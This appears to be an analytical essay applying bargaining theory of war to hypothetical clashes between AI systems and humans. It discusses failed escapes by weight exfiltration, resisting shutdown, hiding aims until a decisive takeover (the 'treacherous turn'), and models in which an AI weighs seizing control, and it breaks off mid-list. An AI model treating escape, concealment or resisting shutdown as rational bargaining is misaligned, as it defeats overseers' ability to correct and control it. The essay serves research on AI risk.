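# Limited Clashes Between AI and Humans as a Source of Information About Strength

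## How bargaining theory explains war, and how it applies to AI

A limited clash between AI and humans is a confrontation that both sides survive and whose outcome at least one of them can see. For example, an AI system might try and fail to copy itself out of a company's servers, break into an outside network before its operators contain it, or resist a shutdown for a time. Some political scientists hold that fighting teaches states how strong their opponents are, and that wars end once both sides have learned enough to agree on terms. It is unclear whether limited clashes could do the same for AI systems and humans, and lead to a settlement before a decisive conflict, after which the loser could no longer bargain or fight. Little published work applies theories of wartime learning to AI, so much of the answer rests on inference from models of war between states.

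### The bargaining range

Bargaining theory starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon put at the centre of the study of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The puzzle is why two sides fight when both know beforehand that war destroys lives and wealth, and both would do better to accept at the start whatever terms they will end up with. Some familiar explanations of war don't solve it. The absence of a world government explains why states are free to use force, but not why they would choose such a destructive method. Nor is it enough that both sides prefer war to the status quo, since they might both prefer some new arrangement to either. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) treats the idea that war is a failure of bargaining as the field's new paradigm.

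An example shows why an arrangement better than war should exist. Suppose an AI side and humans dispute a stake worth 1, perhaps control over computing resources. The AI side would win a decisive conflict with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI side, so it will accept any share of at least 0.5. War is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to humans, so they will concede up to 0.7. Any division that gives the AI side between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both sides better off than fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

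In general, the range runs from p − a to p + h, where p is the AI side's chance of winning, a is its cost of fighting and h is the humans' cost. Its width, a + h, is the value that war would destroy. If the AI side grows stronger and p rises to 0.8, the range moves to 0.7–0.9. The range is still open, so unequal power does not by itself give either side a reason to fight.

Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently. Neither side may prefer a gamble on the whole stake to a certain share with the same average value. And the stake must be divisible, or side payments must be able to substitute for dividing it. Fearon considers all three assumptions mild for states, but they are less obviously mild for AI. An AI that could achieve its goal only with full control would find a share of 0.6 nearly worthless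 and would take the gamble instead. The model also measures the costs of fighting relative to how much a side values the stake. An AI that cared intensely about the stake and little about damage to itself would therefore have a small a, and its lowest acceptable share would be close to its probability of winning.

### Why rational sides may still fight

If two sides fight even though a bargaining range exists, something must have stopped them from finding a deal inside it or from trusting that deal. Fearon found two causes convincing: private information that each side has a motive to misrepresent, and commitment problems.

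Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or costs that the other doesn't. Suppose the AI side puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while humans put it at 0.5. If fighting costs each side 0.1, the AI side wants at least 0.7 of what is at stake and humans will concede at most 0.6, so no deal satisfies both. This happens whenever the AI side's estimate exceeds the humans' estimate by more than the combined costs, as it does here (0.3 against 0.2).

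Optimism alone does not explain why rational sides fight, because two fully rational sides with the same evidence should reach the same estimate of their relative strength. A rational disagreement has to come from evidence that only one side holds. Both would gain by sharing such evidence, but each also wants good terms. A weak side gains by claiming to be strong, and a strong side may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. In Fearon's model, a statement that requires no sacrifice changes neither the opponent's demand nor the risk of war, because every speaker, whatever its private information, would choose the statement that brought the smallest demand.

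Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan that began in 1904. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about the recent reforms of its own army. It could not use this knowledge in the negotiations because Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

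War can also break out between sides that agree on the odds. Suppose p is still 0.6, but the AI side does not know whether fighting would cost humans 0.1 or 0.3. Either type of human would accept a demand of 0.7. Only humans with the high cost would accept 0.9, and those with the low cost would fight, leaving the AI side with its war value of 0.5. The larger demand gives the AI side more on average whenever it thinks the high cost is more likely than not. A rational AI side would then risk war in the hope of better terms.

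A commitment problem arises when both sides want the same deal but one cannot trust the other to keep it, and it can occur even when neither side has secrets. A side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to today's terms, a large advantage from striking first tempts both sides to cheat, and a concession may give the opponent the means to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Better knowledge of who would win does not remove this mistrust. Fearon also considered stakes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, and found them a less compelling cause of war. Powell (2006) argued that these cases are really commitment problems.

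Fearon remarked in his article that if words cannot convey strength, a state may have to fight to show it, and a rising state may seek out armed conflict because others underrate it. But he also knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their chances of winning because the other side refused to back down, although they often revised their view of its willingness to fight. He thought this might mean that limits on reasoning matter more than secrets in disputes about strength. If so, evidence may not bring the two sides to agree.

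### War as a lottery and war as a process

The calculation above treats war as a costly lottery, a single gamble that ends all bargaining. According to Powell (2004), in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, much of the formal work on war had made the same assumption. He instead modeled war as a costly process in which states risk military collapse and can learn about each other as they fight. The case for treating fighting as part of the bargaining is largely historical. As Wagner (2000) pointed out in *Bargaining and War*, nearly all wars end because the two sides agree to stop, rather than because one of them can no longer fight.

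Wikisum's *Wagner*, a set of graduate students' reading notes, quotes the article on what the lottery could represent. It could be a fight to the finish after a refused offer, in which case the model leaves out wars that end in a settlement. Or it could summarize what each side expects from the eventual settlement, in which case the model does not explain where those expectations come from. Wagner took his answer from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who distinguished absolute war, a fight to disarm the enemy, from the more limited wars that states usually wage. Limited operations can change what the enemy expects from a longer war. On this view, fighting is an experiment that tests "competing hypotheses about the outcome of a war fought to the finish". Later models, including the one in Slantchev (2003), *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, work out how this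 learning might end a war.

The process view, too, has trouble explaining the historical record. Fearon (2007) observed in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that virtually all wars, between or within states, include significant periods when the combatants fight without making serious offers. He explains this using the case of a government that faces rebels of unknown strength. Rebels who accept a modest offer reveal that they are weak, and the government cannot credibly promise not to cut the offer afterwards. Weak rebels therefore have a reason to hold out.

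For AI, whether a limited clash can matter depends on which of the two pictures applies. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives an extreme version of the lottery. An AI system earns a fixed reward at every step and faces a constant chance that humans will shut it down. At any step it can give up a fixed amount of reward, once, to seize control for good, and the model assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step and the system values each step at 99% of the one before, continued cooperation is worth about 50 steps of reward. Seizing control is worth 99 steps minus the amount given up, so the system does better by seizing control if that amount is less than about 49 steps of reward. Saklakov also proves that no stable peace exists when the AI system would lose nothing by confrontation,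 because humans who foresee this will act first. Since the model has no failed attempts, neither side can learn from one.

### Goldstein's case that AI and humans are likely to fight

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applied the bargaining model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, published in *AI and Society* in July 2025. He considers AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans and that can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He uses "war" to mean any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict. He concludes that both standard causes of war would be unusually strong between AI and humanity.

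He gives seven reasons why the strength of an AI side is hard to judge. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, do not convert into a chance of winning a conflict. The fighting might be over information and networks, where there is little track record, and weapons that kill people may do nothing to software. There has been no earlier war between AI and humans to learn from. Researchers have little insight into how a trained system will pursue its goals. Such systems can also behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training, and they may make decisions in nanoseconds.

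All this makes the odds uncertain, but it doesn't show that the two sides will disagree about them. If both sides put the AI side's chance of winning at 0.6 and are equally unsure of it, a bargaining range still exists. Goldstein recognises this and adds reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems and humans may analyse the same evidence in different ways, many people may refuse to believe that an AI system could win, and both sides have motives to bluff. Only bluffing is part of Fearon's strict account of rational war. This distinction affects what a clash could achieve, because a side that distrusts its opponent's words may still believe an outcome it can see, but two sides that reason differently about the same test scores may also reason differently about the same failed escape.

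Limited clashes would most directly address the lack of a track record, but Goldstein does not make this point. He cites Wagner's article when he distinguishes limited war from total war, but does not develop the idea that the two sides learn from fighting. He instead proposes better tests of AI capabilities, research into how models work internally, and war games, all of which provide information without a fight.

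The paper's bargaining range contains a slip. War destroys a share d of the stake, so war is worth p(1 − d) to side A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to side B. Goldstein gives these two values as the ends of the range, but the second is the least B will accept, so A's share can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, both printed limits equal 0.4 and the range is empty, while the corrected range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. His argument does not depend on the printed range.

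His main concern about commitment is power shifts. He expects AI systems to grow stronger through larger training runs, sudden jumps in ability, and perhaps work on their own improvement, so humans could not trust them to honour an early bargain. Some of the most likely subjects of negotiation would also shift power, such as an off-switch, which would weaken an AI system that accepted it.

His other commitment problem concerns escalation. In a total war each side tries to incapacitate the other completely, while in a limited war a side may only want a better position in later talks. Goldstein models the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to show it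 too. States have met this condition by using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are conspicuous lines such as a coast, a border, or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Focal points work best when both sides have something similar to protect. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory comparable to those of humans, and the data centres they run on may be inside human cities, so Goldstein fears that a war with AI would escalate towards total war.

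This worry is weaker for the smallest clashes. When operators block an AI system's escape attempt, the clash stays limited because the system lacks the means to escalate, so the two sides don't need to agree on a limit. The lack of focal points would matter more once an AI side could escalate but chose not to.

The argument depends heavily on AI having roughly human-level power, which Goldstein regards as a wide middle band. A much weaker AI would pose little risk, and a much stronger one would lose almost nothing by fighting humans, as humans lose almost nothing by stepping on an anthill. Under the formula, if the AI side would win with probability 0.99 and lose only 0.01 by fighting, it will accept nothing below 0.98 of the stake. Peace would still be better than war for both sides, but humans could keep at most 0.02. So the faster AI systems passed through the middle band, the fewer clashes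 there would be while a settlement was still worth much to humans.

Even a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting could be a poor one for humans. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, notes that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without an agreement, which for humans can be less than they had before AI existed. In the paper's model, an AI side that does not care about humans leaves them as well off as before only while they have leverage over it, either because it depends on what they supply or because they can inflict losses on it that are large compared with what it can produce.

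### What counts as a limited clash

Bargaining theory may apply to a dangerous AI system even if the system resembles an epidemic more than a government one can negotiate with. Mohseni requires only three things: the two sides can have different preferences, each can affect what the other gets, and the division between them depends on what would happen without agreement. The preferences summarize observable behaviour and imply nothing about what goes on inside the system. The sides don't have to talk, either. By the same reasoning, if a company tightened its controls after an escape attempt and the AI system then stopped trying to escape, the two would have reached a settlement of sorts.

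The three cases at the start would test different things. A failed escape tests an AI system's skill against its containment. A break-in shows what the system can do to outsiders before anyone stops it, and a refused shutdown shows whether the operators can still overrule it. Each counts as a limited clash only if both sides survive it, and it can be unclear whether the AI side has. The operators may delete the system that tried to escape while copies of it, or successors with similar goals, keep running. Goldstein allows the AI party in a war to be one system, a swarm of copies, or a coalition of different systems. The AI side can learn from a clash only if whatever remains of that party finds out what happened.

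The outcome of a clash may be visible to only one side. If an AI system breaks into a network and nobody notices, the AI side learns something about human defences while humans learn nothing, so the two sides' estimates of their relative strength may move further apart. In an incident, an AI system acts against its operators' instructions or limits, but it may not be trying to gain power. The incident may reveal carelessness or a misread instruction more than how strong the system would be in a contest.

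A useful clash would have to bring the two sides' estimates close enough together for a deal. In the earlier example, the AI side put its chance of winning at 0.8, humans put it at 0.5, and no deal was possible. Suppose an escape attempt then narrowly fails. The AI side lowers its estimate to 0.65, and humans, alarmed at how far the attempt got, raise theirs to 0.6. The AI side would now accept as little as 0.55 and humans would concede up to 0.7, so a deal is possible. It is still unclear whether an AI system would ever risk such a clash, whether both sides would draw the right lesson from it, and whether either could trust the resulting deal.

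## The case that small clashes teach both sides and allow a settlement

The case for limited clashes is that fights reveal strength more reliably than claims do. A weak side can claim to be strong without losing anything, but it cannot win fights as often as a strong side would. Wagner contrasted war with commerce, where a buyer and a seller can reveal what they know only by holding out for a better price, and each decides how long to hold out while considering the impression this makes. Meirowitz (2023), in *On Some Connections between Negotiating while Fighting and Bargaining*, quotes Wagner's view that fighting is "much less subject to manipulation by adversaries".

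In Wagner's model, as Wikisum outlines it, two states take turns making offers while they fight. Each compares an offer with what it expects from a fight to the finish, which depends on how likely it is to disarm the other side, how soon, and what it would lose in each period of fighting. If both states knew these numbers, the threatened one would concede enough to prevent a war. Wagner therefore gives each state its own expectations, which battles can change, and the war can stop once their expectations allow a deal. Langlois and Langlois (2011) note in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* that he did not work out how rational states would bargain under this uncertainty. Later models do work this out, usually by assuming that only one side is uncertain.

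### A worked example

An invented example shows how a clash could help AI and humans to settle. Suppose an AI side is either strong, with a 0.6 probability of winning a decisive conflict, or weak, with a 0.2 probability. The AI side knows which it is, while humans think the two equally likely. The stake is worth 1 and a decisive conflict reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so a strong AI side will accept any share of at least 0.5, and a weak one any share of at least 0.1. Humans make one final offer, and a refusal leads to decisive conflict.

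Humans have two sensible offers, 0.5 and 0.1. Both types of AI side would accept 0.5, which leaves humans with 0.5 for certain. Only a weak AI side would accept 0.1, which leaves humans with 0.9. A strong one would reject it and fight, and humans would get their value for war, 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If humans think the AI side is strong with probability q, the low offer is worth 0.9(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.9 − 0.6q to them, which is more than 0.5 when q is below 2/3. At the start q is 0.5, so humans make the low offer, and the risk of decisive conflict is 0.5.

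Now suppose a limited clash comes before the offer, and a strong AI side wins it with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3. Humans then revise their estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from evidence. If the AI side wins, q rises to (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7. This is above 2/3, so humans offer 0.5 and both types settle. If the AI side loses, q falls to 0.3, humans offer 0.1, and a strong AI side refuses. The AI side loses the clash half the time and is strong in 30% of those cases, so the total risk of decisive conflict is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

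If the clash itself escalates into decisive conflict with probability r, the total risk of decisive conflict is r + 0.15(1 − r), which is below 0.5 as long as r is below 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41. A clash could therefore carry a serious risk of escalation and still make decisive conflict less likely overall.

The gains are very uneven, though. These are the average payoffs when the clash costs nothing and cannot escalate:

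| | No clash | One limited clash |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of decisive conflict | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Humans | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Strong AI side | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weak AI side | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Most of the benefit goes to the weak AI side, because it sometimes wins the clash by luck and gets the terms meant for a strong one. Humans gain only 0.01, so even slight damage from the clash would cancel their gain. They would also want the risk of escalation to be far below the limit of 0.41. A decisive conflict with an AI side of unknown strength is worth 0.5 to them on average, so a clash that escalates with probability r is worth 0.61(1 − r) + 0.5r. This exceeds the 0.6 they get without a clash only while r is below about 0.09. The strong AI side gains nothing, which affects whether it would start such a clash.

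The result also depends on how informative the clash is. If a strong AI side won with probability 0.6 and a weak one with 0.4, an AI win would raise q only to 0.6. Humans would still make the low offer, and the risk would stay at 0.5. Two such clashes in a row would lower the total risk to 0.32, because two AI wins would raise q to 0.69.

Accurate evidence can also raise the risk of conflict. If humans begin with q at 0.7 and there is no clash, they offer 0.5 and there is no risk of conflict. If the original clash comes first and the AI side loses it, q drops to 0.5 and humans switch to the low offer, which a strong AI side refuses. The clash therefore raises the overall risk from zero to 0.21. The case for limited clashes is strongest when humans would otherwise risk making a low offer.

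### What offers reveal and what battles reveal

The low offer in the example tests the AI side's strength, because only a weak AI side accepts it. Bargaining theorists use the term "screening" for learning an opponent's type from which offers it accepts or refuses. Most models of wartime bargaining combine screening with evidence from battles.

Filson and Werner (2007), in *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War*, extended their 2002 model, in which an attacker does not know which of two types of defender it faces. Only the attacker makes offers, and limited resources allow at most two battles. Each battle uses up resources and can shift the military balance. War can begin when the attacker underrates the defender and demands too much. A strong defender fights to show that it need not concede as much, and the attacker then improves its offer. The 2007 version allows more types and more battles,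 and Filson and Werner solved it numerically.

How much a state can learn from a battle depends on what it does not know about its opponent. *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin 2021) summarizes Powell's comparison of uncertainty about an opponent's costs with uncertainty about its power. If only the costs are uncertain and the uninformed state can make many offers before the first battle, the chance of a battle approaches zero. If power is uncertain, the states may have to fight at least one battle, and the uninformed state learns both from its opponent's refusals and from the result. Meirowitz points out that Powell's model makes battles unusually informative, since a single period of fighting can reveal everything.

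Humans might not know how capable an AI side is, or how much it would mind being shut down or retrained. By inference from Powell's model, the case for learning through clashes is stronger when the uncertainty is about capability, because offers alone could in principle reveal how much an AI side minds a fight.

A refusal is evidence of strength only if holding out is worse for a weak side than for a strong one. Meirowitz gives the condition for refusing when a side can either accept a poor offer worth x now, or fight for one period and then accept a better offer worth y. If fighting for that period is worth w and the side values the next period at a fraction δ of this one, refusing is better when w + δy is greater than x. A side that fights well has a higher w, so it is readier to refuse. If there is no fighting during the talks, w drops out of the condition. Strong and weak sides then have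 the same reason to hold out, so a refusal is not evidence of strength.

This matters for AI because incidents so far have been separate episodes, with ordinary work in between. Whether strong or weak, an AI system that ignored an offer while working as usual would lose little by waiting, so humans would learn little about its strength from its silence. On this reasoning, a limited clash could provide evidence of strength directly and also help humans learn more from how the system responds to offers.

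### Slantchev's principle of convergence

Slantchev gave the learning view one of its fullest formal statements. In his model, two states fight over a fixed number of military objectives, one battle at a time, and take turns making settlement offers between battles. A state that loses all its objectives collapses, and the winner dictates the terms. One state does not know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or strong, so it does not know its chance of winning each battle. The opponent knows its own strength. If both states knew the opponent's strength, they would settle on the first offer even though luck would still decide any battle, so uncertainty about strength causes the fighting in the model.

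After each battle, the first state revises its estimate by Bayes' rule, as humans do in the worked example. The opponent has no control over this evidence, because the model does not allow a side to lose on purpose. A weak opponent can make the same demands as a strong one, but not for long while it loses battles. Because luck also affects the results, no run of battles completely rules out a type of opponent. A refused offer can, because an opponent that refuses an offer a weak one would have accepted is not weak.

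Slantchev concluded that behaviour in negotiations carries more information than battles, although each side can manipulate its own behaviour. This qualifies Wagner's emphasis on fighting. In slides for a 2003 presentation, Slantchev explained that battles still help negotiations, because states can learn more from each other's bargaining when they know that fighting will partly reveal their strength anyway.

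In the article's main result, patient states reach a settlement within three rounds of offers. The first state opens with an offer that only a weak opponent accepts. A moderately strong opponent then makes an acceptable counteroffer, while a strong one demands so much that another battle follows. The first state now knows its opponent is strong and offers terms that the opponent will accept.

Under Slantchev's principle of convergence, fighting stops being useful once it no longer provides information. This happens when the two sides agree closely enough on how likely the various outcomes are, even if they don't agree on who would win. A state can therefore settle without expecting defeat, and a state that expects to lose a long war may still benefit from a short one if its opponent overestimates its strength. In the model, wars last longer when the possible types differ more in strength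 and when the states care more about the future. Applied to AI, the principle sets a fairly low bar for a settlement, because humans would not have to convince an AI side that it was bound to lose, as long as the two sides had similar estimates of its chances.

In a 2006 note, Slantchev corrected an error that Yoji Sekiya had pointed out in the proof of the three-round result. The error concerned the moderately strong opponent's counteroffer. A state that receives an acceptable counteroffer should conclude that its opponent is only moderately strong and hold out for better terms, but the original calculation assumed that the state would still think its opponent might be strong.

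With the error removed, a moderately strong opponent may do better by hiding its strength. In one of Slantchev's numerical examples, two states fight over ten objectives. The first state wins a battle with probability 0.75 against a moderately strong opponent and 0.15 against a strong one, and it initially puts the chance that its opponent is strong at 10%. One victory lowers this estimate to about 2%, and one defeat raises it to about 27%. When the first state holds six objectives, a moderately strong opponent that makes an acceptable offer gets 0.26 of the benefits. If it instead copies the strong opponent's hopeless demand and waits, it can expect 0.56.

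The original pattern therefore holds only if the opponents' patience falls within a middle range, and for some parameter values there may be no such range. When opponents are more patient, both moderately strong and strong ones make demands that they know the first state will refuse. After another battle, the first state makes an offer that only the moderately strong opponent accepts. Slantchev maintained that the article's main conclusions still stand, including that negotiations reveal more information. But under the correction, the first state cannot tell from a patient opponent's own proposals whether that opponent is moderately strong or strong, and has to learn this from battles and from the answers to its own offers.

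### What a failed escape could show each side

None of these models is about AI, so applying them to a failed escape is an inference. Humans would be like Slantchev's first state, uncertain of the AI side's strength. How much the clash changed their estimate would depend on how much more likely a strong AI side would be than a weak one to get the same result. In the worked example the ratio is 0.7 to 0.3.

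If an AI agent tried an expired password and gave up, humans would learn little, because systems of almost any ability might do this. They would learn more if an agent obtained valid passwords, copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server, and failed only because its payment for the server did not go through. Few weak systems would get that far. The steps of an escape resemble the objectives in Slantchev's model, and an attempt that fails at the last step could raise humans' estimate of the AI's strength even though humans won.

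Containment could show the AI side how quickly operators noticed, whether they found every copy, and whether an outside company cooperated with them. It could also show something about how much humans would give up, because operators who shut down a profitable system on slight suspicion are evidently willing to lose money to keep control. An AI side that had expected a slow response would lower its estimate of its chances, provided some part of it survived to learn what had happened.

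Most of the models above assume that only one side is uncertain, so they do not cover a clash that corrects both sides' beliefs at once, as the narrowly failed escape did in the earlier example.

Offers are harder to translate to the AI case. Operators might promise an AI system more computing time, or to keep its weights after it is retired, if it stays within its limits. They could then observe whether it accepts and whether its behaviour changes. Without such offers, humans would have to learn from the results of clashes alone, which are less informative than offers on Slantchev's account.

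An AI system's beliefs about its overseers could also affect the terms of a settlement. Meirowitz draws on economic research into bargaining when private information gradually leaks out. If both sides know how fast it leaks, the uninformed side waits to learn more, which delays agreement. If the informed side overestimates how fast it leaks, the two sides agree quickly, on terms that favour the uninformed side. By inference, an AI system that overestimated what humans could learn from its logs might settle early, on terms that favour the humans.

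### Whether beliefs can converge without a deal

Some critics of the principle of convergence share its view of war as bargaining. In Slantchev's model the sides take turns at fixed intervals, so refusing an offer always means suffering the losses of another battle before the next one. In Langlois and Langlois's model the sides can make and accept offers at any moment, which removes the fixed delay and with it the reason to accept a given offer sooner. Both sides then hold to extreme demands, hoping the other will give in, until they have fought much of the war. Their uncertainty shrinks over time, but they don't try to narrow their differences. Langlois and Langlois add that making the turns ever shorter would not produce the same result, since even very short turns leave some loss from waiting.

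Their model leaves out uncertainty about military capability, which they considered beyond the article's scope. Its losses follow the engineer Frederick Lanchester's equations for attrition in battle, with no element of chance. Battles in the model therefore cannot give the kind of evidence about strength that a failed escape might. The objection is still serious because two sides can learn more about each other and still refuse to concede.

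Whether this argument carries over to AI depends partly on timing. AI incidents tend to end when operators regain control, and an investigation follows. This gives both sides pauses, like the turns in Slantchev's model, when either could make an offer before the next clash. A long struggle over networks, with no clear breaks, would be closer to the war that Langlois and Langlois describe.

### Why learning about strength can be slow

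Fearon and Jin raise a more direct difficulty, because in their model the private information can be about capability itself. A government makes offers to a rebel group that is either weak or strong. Each refusal leads to a period of fighting, which ends in victory for one side or in stalemate and a new offer. When the private information is only about costs, war is short, because the government cannot stop itself from improving a refused offer and the rebels soon get terms that even a strong group would accept. In one example with monthly offers, the average war lasts less than two months and none lasts more than three, while with daily offers none lasts more than three days.

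A small difference in capability changes this. Fearon and Jin kept the monthly offers but assumed that a strong group wins 51% of the wars that end in military victory and a weak group wins 49%. The average war then lasts 4.4 months and the longest lasts nine months. In another example, the government can never defeat a strong group, and a weak group would hold out for three years on average. The average war then lasts 3.4 years and the longest lasts 8.7 years.

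The delay comes from deals that one side would regret, and the worked example has these too. If humans offered 0.4, only a weak AI side would accept, and they would keep 0.6. But war against a weak AI side is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to them, so they would learn from the acceptance that they had offered too much. The same is true of every offer between 0.3 and 0.5. In Fearon and Jin's model, offers have to rise through a range like this before they satisfy a strong group, and weak groups hardly ever accept them on the way. If weak groups often did, the government would do better to keep its offers low.

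The delay can be longer still when nobody can enforce a deal, a possibility that Slantchev's model assumes away. This is the problem that Fearon had described in 2007, in which weak rebels hold out for fear that accepting a modest offer would bring them worse terms. Offers can then no longer separate weak groups from strong ones, and only fighting can. The later paper works out how long the fighting lasts. Unless one side collapses first, its length is about

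ln(o/o*) / (λ_w − λ_s),

where o is the government's initial odds that the rebels are weak, o* is the odds at which it would offer terms that both types accept, and λ_w and λ_s are the rates at which fighting would bring a decisive end against a weak group and a strong one. Suppose humans start at odds of 3 to 1 that an AI side is weak and would make the generous offer at even odds. If continued conflict would defeat a weak AI side at a rate of once a year and could not defeat a strong one, the fighting lasts ln 3, or about 1.1 years. If the difference between the rates is half as large, it lasts twice as long.

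That figure assumes that rebels who reveal their weakness get only the least they would accept. If they can instead expect the most the government would concede to a weak group, and the government is confident enough at the start that they are weak, the government first makes some serious offers. If the rebels refuse these, the two sides fight for a long time without serious offers.

The government learns something from rebels' survival only if strong rebels are more likely to survive than weak ones. The same would hold for AI. If operators could delete every system that tried to escape, however capable, humans would learn nothing from survival and would have to look at how far each attempt got. They would also learn nothing from survival if copies always survived somewhere.

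Fearon and Jin's results partly support the learning view. In their model, a war can end in a negotiated settlement even when nobody can enforce a deal, and evidence from the fighting finally makes the government willing to offer one. This returns the emphasis to battles, where Wagner had put it. The results also suggest that clashes which clearly distinguish strong AI systems from weak ones would be far more useful than a larger number of ambiguous ones. Fearon and Jin propose that third parties guarantee agreements, which would reduce the need to learn by fighting, but it is unclear who could give an AI system such a guarantee.

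The worked example avoids the problem by making the humans' offer final. If humans could instead make a new offer after a refusal, and only a strong AI side refused 0.1, they would follow a refusal with 0.5, so a weak AI side would refuse 0.1 as well. A refusal would then give humans no information about strength. If the AI side had lost the first clash, q would stay at 0.3 until further clashes changed it, and the AI side would need to win two more of these than it lost before q passed 2/3. A strong AI side would usually manage this within several clashes, but each one brings a new chance of escalation. Ten clashes, each with a 5% chance of turning decisive, would carry a combined risk of about 40%, nearly the limit for the single clash. The model also keeps strength constant, whereas an AI side might change considerably in the time that so many clashes would take.

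## The case that a capable AI would not risk a small clash

In the worked example, a strong AI side gained nothing from a limited clash, and in practice it might have much to lose. In bargaining models, both sides know from the start that they have a dispute. A misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those of the people responsible for it, might be able to hide the dispute. It could then behave well until it expected to win, so the first real clash would be the decisive one.

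### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his story, AI systems take on more and more driving and military work. Now and then one makes a terrible mistake, such as steering a truck into oncoming traffic. The mistakes become rarer as the systems improve, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a far more general system and test it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world. It cooperates, so they release it, and once it is strong enough it strikes without warning.

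In this scenario, humans can learn nothing about the system's aims from its good behaviour, because a weak system with hostile aims would behave just as well as one with good aims.

The AI need not plan the turn in advance. Bostrom also describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by giving good answers and earning money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then it was not pretending to be helpful, and there was no dispute that a small clash could have revealed.

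The usual reason for expecting a capable AI to hide its aims is that humans can do more to a defeated AI system than a victorious state can usually do to its opponent. A state that loses a border skirmish keeps its aims and most of its army, whereas an AI system that shows its aims too early may lose everything, because its developers can retrain it or shut it down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, concludes that early disclosure would be self-defeating.

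There is little experimental evidence. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how the evaluation team of TrojAI, a research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, tried to produce a treacherous turn in agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The team used simple environments in which a signal or another agent stood in for the human observer, and set the rewards so that a turn would earn more. No agent developed one through ordinary training, but the team could easily build the behaviour in by tampering with the training data or having agents imitate examples. The failure to find natural cases is weak evidence about systems that can plan, since these agents could only have found the turn by chance.

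### Why warnings may come only from weak systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, reach a similar conclusion in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the title question with "maybe" but think clear warning shots are unlikely. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second, so a disaster that humans survive would almost certainly come from a much less capable system.

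They also doubt that danger grows in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (ability far beyond that of humans) would not destroy a tenth of the planet. There may be no level of ability at which a system would alarm everyone but still be too weak to do harm.

On this view, people could easily draw the wrong lesson from a weak system's failure. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable causes and fix them. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers can't trace the fault to a part, so they retrain the system until the behaviour becomes rare.

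This is a problem for the learning models too, because they assume that every battle is against the same opponent. The AI that fails today may be a different system from the one that could win a decisive conflict, and years behind it in ability. Humans can learn about the later system from a clash with the earlier one only to the extent that the two are alike.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), is more hopeful about learning from early failures, noting that humans might catch AI systems attempting a takeover. People sometimes get difficult technical projects right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising in similar settings where less is at stake. He accepts that this may not work for AI, but says the claim that it won't needs a separate argument.

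How much humans could learn from a small clash depends largely on the size of the gap between the systems that fail and the systems that could win. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith argues that by the time the first superintelligent system arrived, many slightly weaker systems would already exist, some of them working on security and oversight. If the gaps between generations were that small, humans could learn a good deal about one generation from a clash with the previous one. But if systems above some level of ability can reliably hide their aims, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, humans would see clashes only with systems below the lower level and would have to hope that the lessons still held at the higher one.

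### When seeking power is rational

Whether a system would hide or act depends on its incentives, which Carlsmith analyzes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He starts with the abilities and goals that a rational takeover attempt requires. The system must be able to make plans, act on them, and carry them through, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it.

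Even a system like this would attempt a takeover only if it preferred its best takeover plan to its best alternative. Carlsmith lists five things that affect the choice:

- how much the system values its best alternative to a takeover
- how much it values the world it would control after succeeding
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it thinks success is
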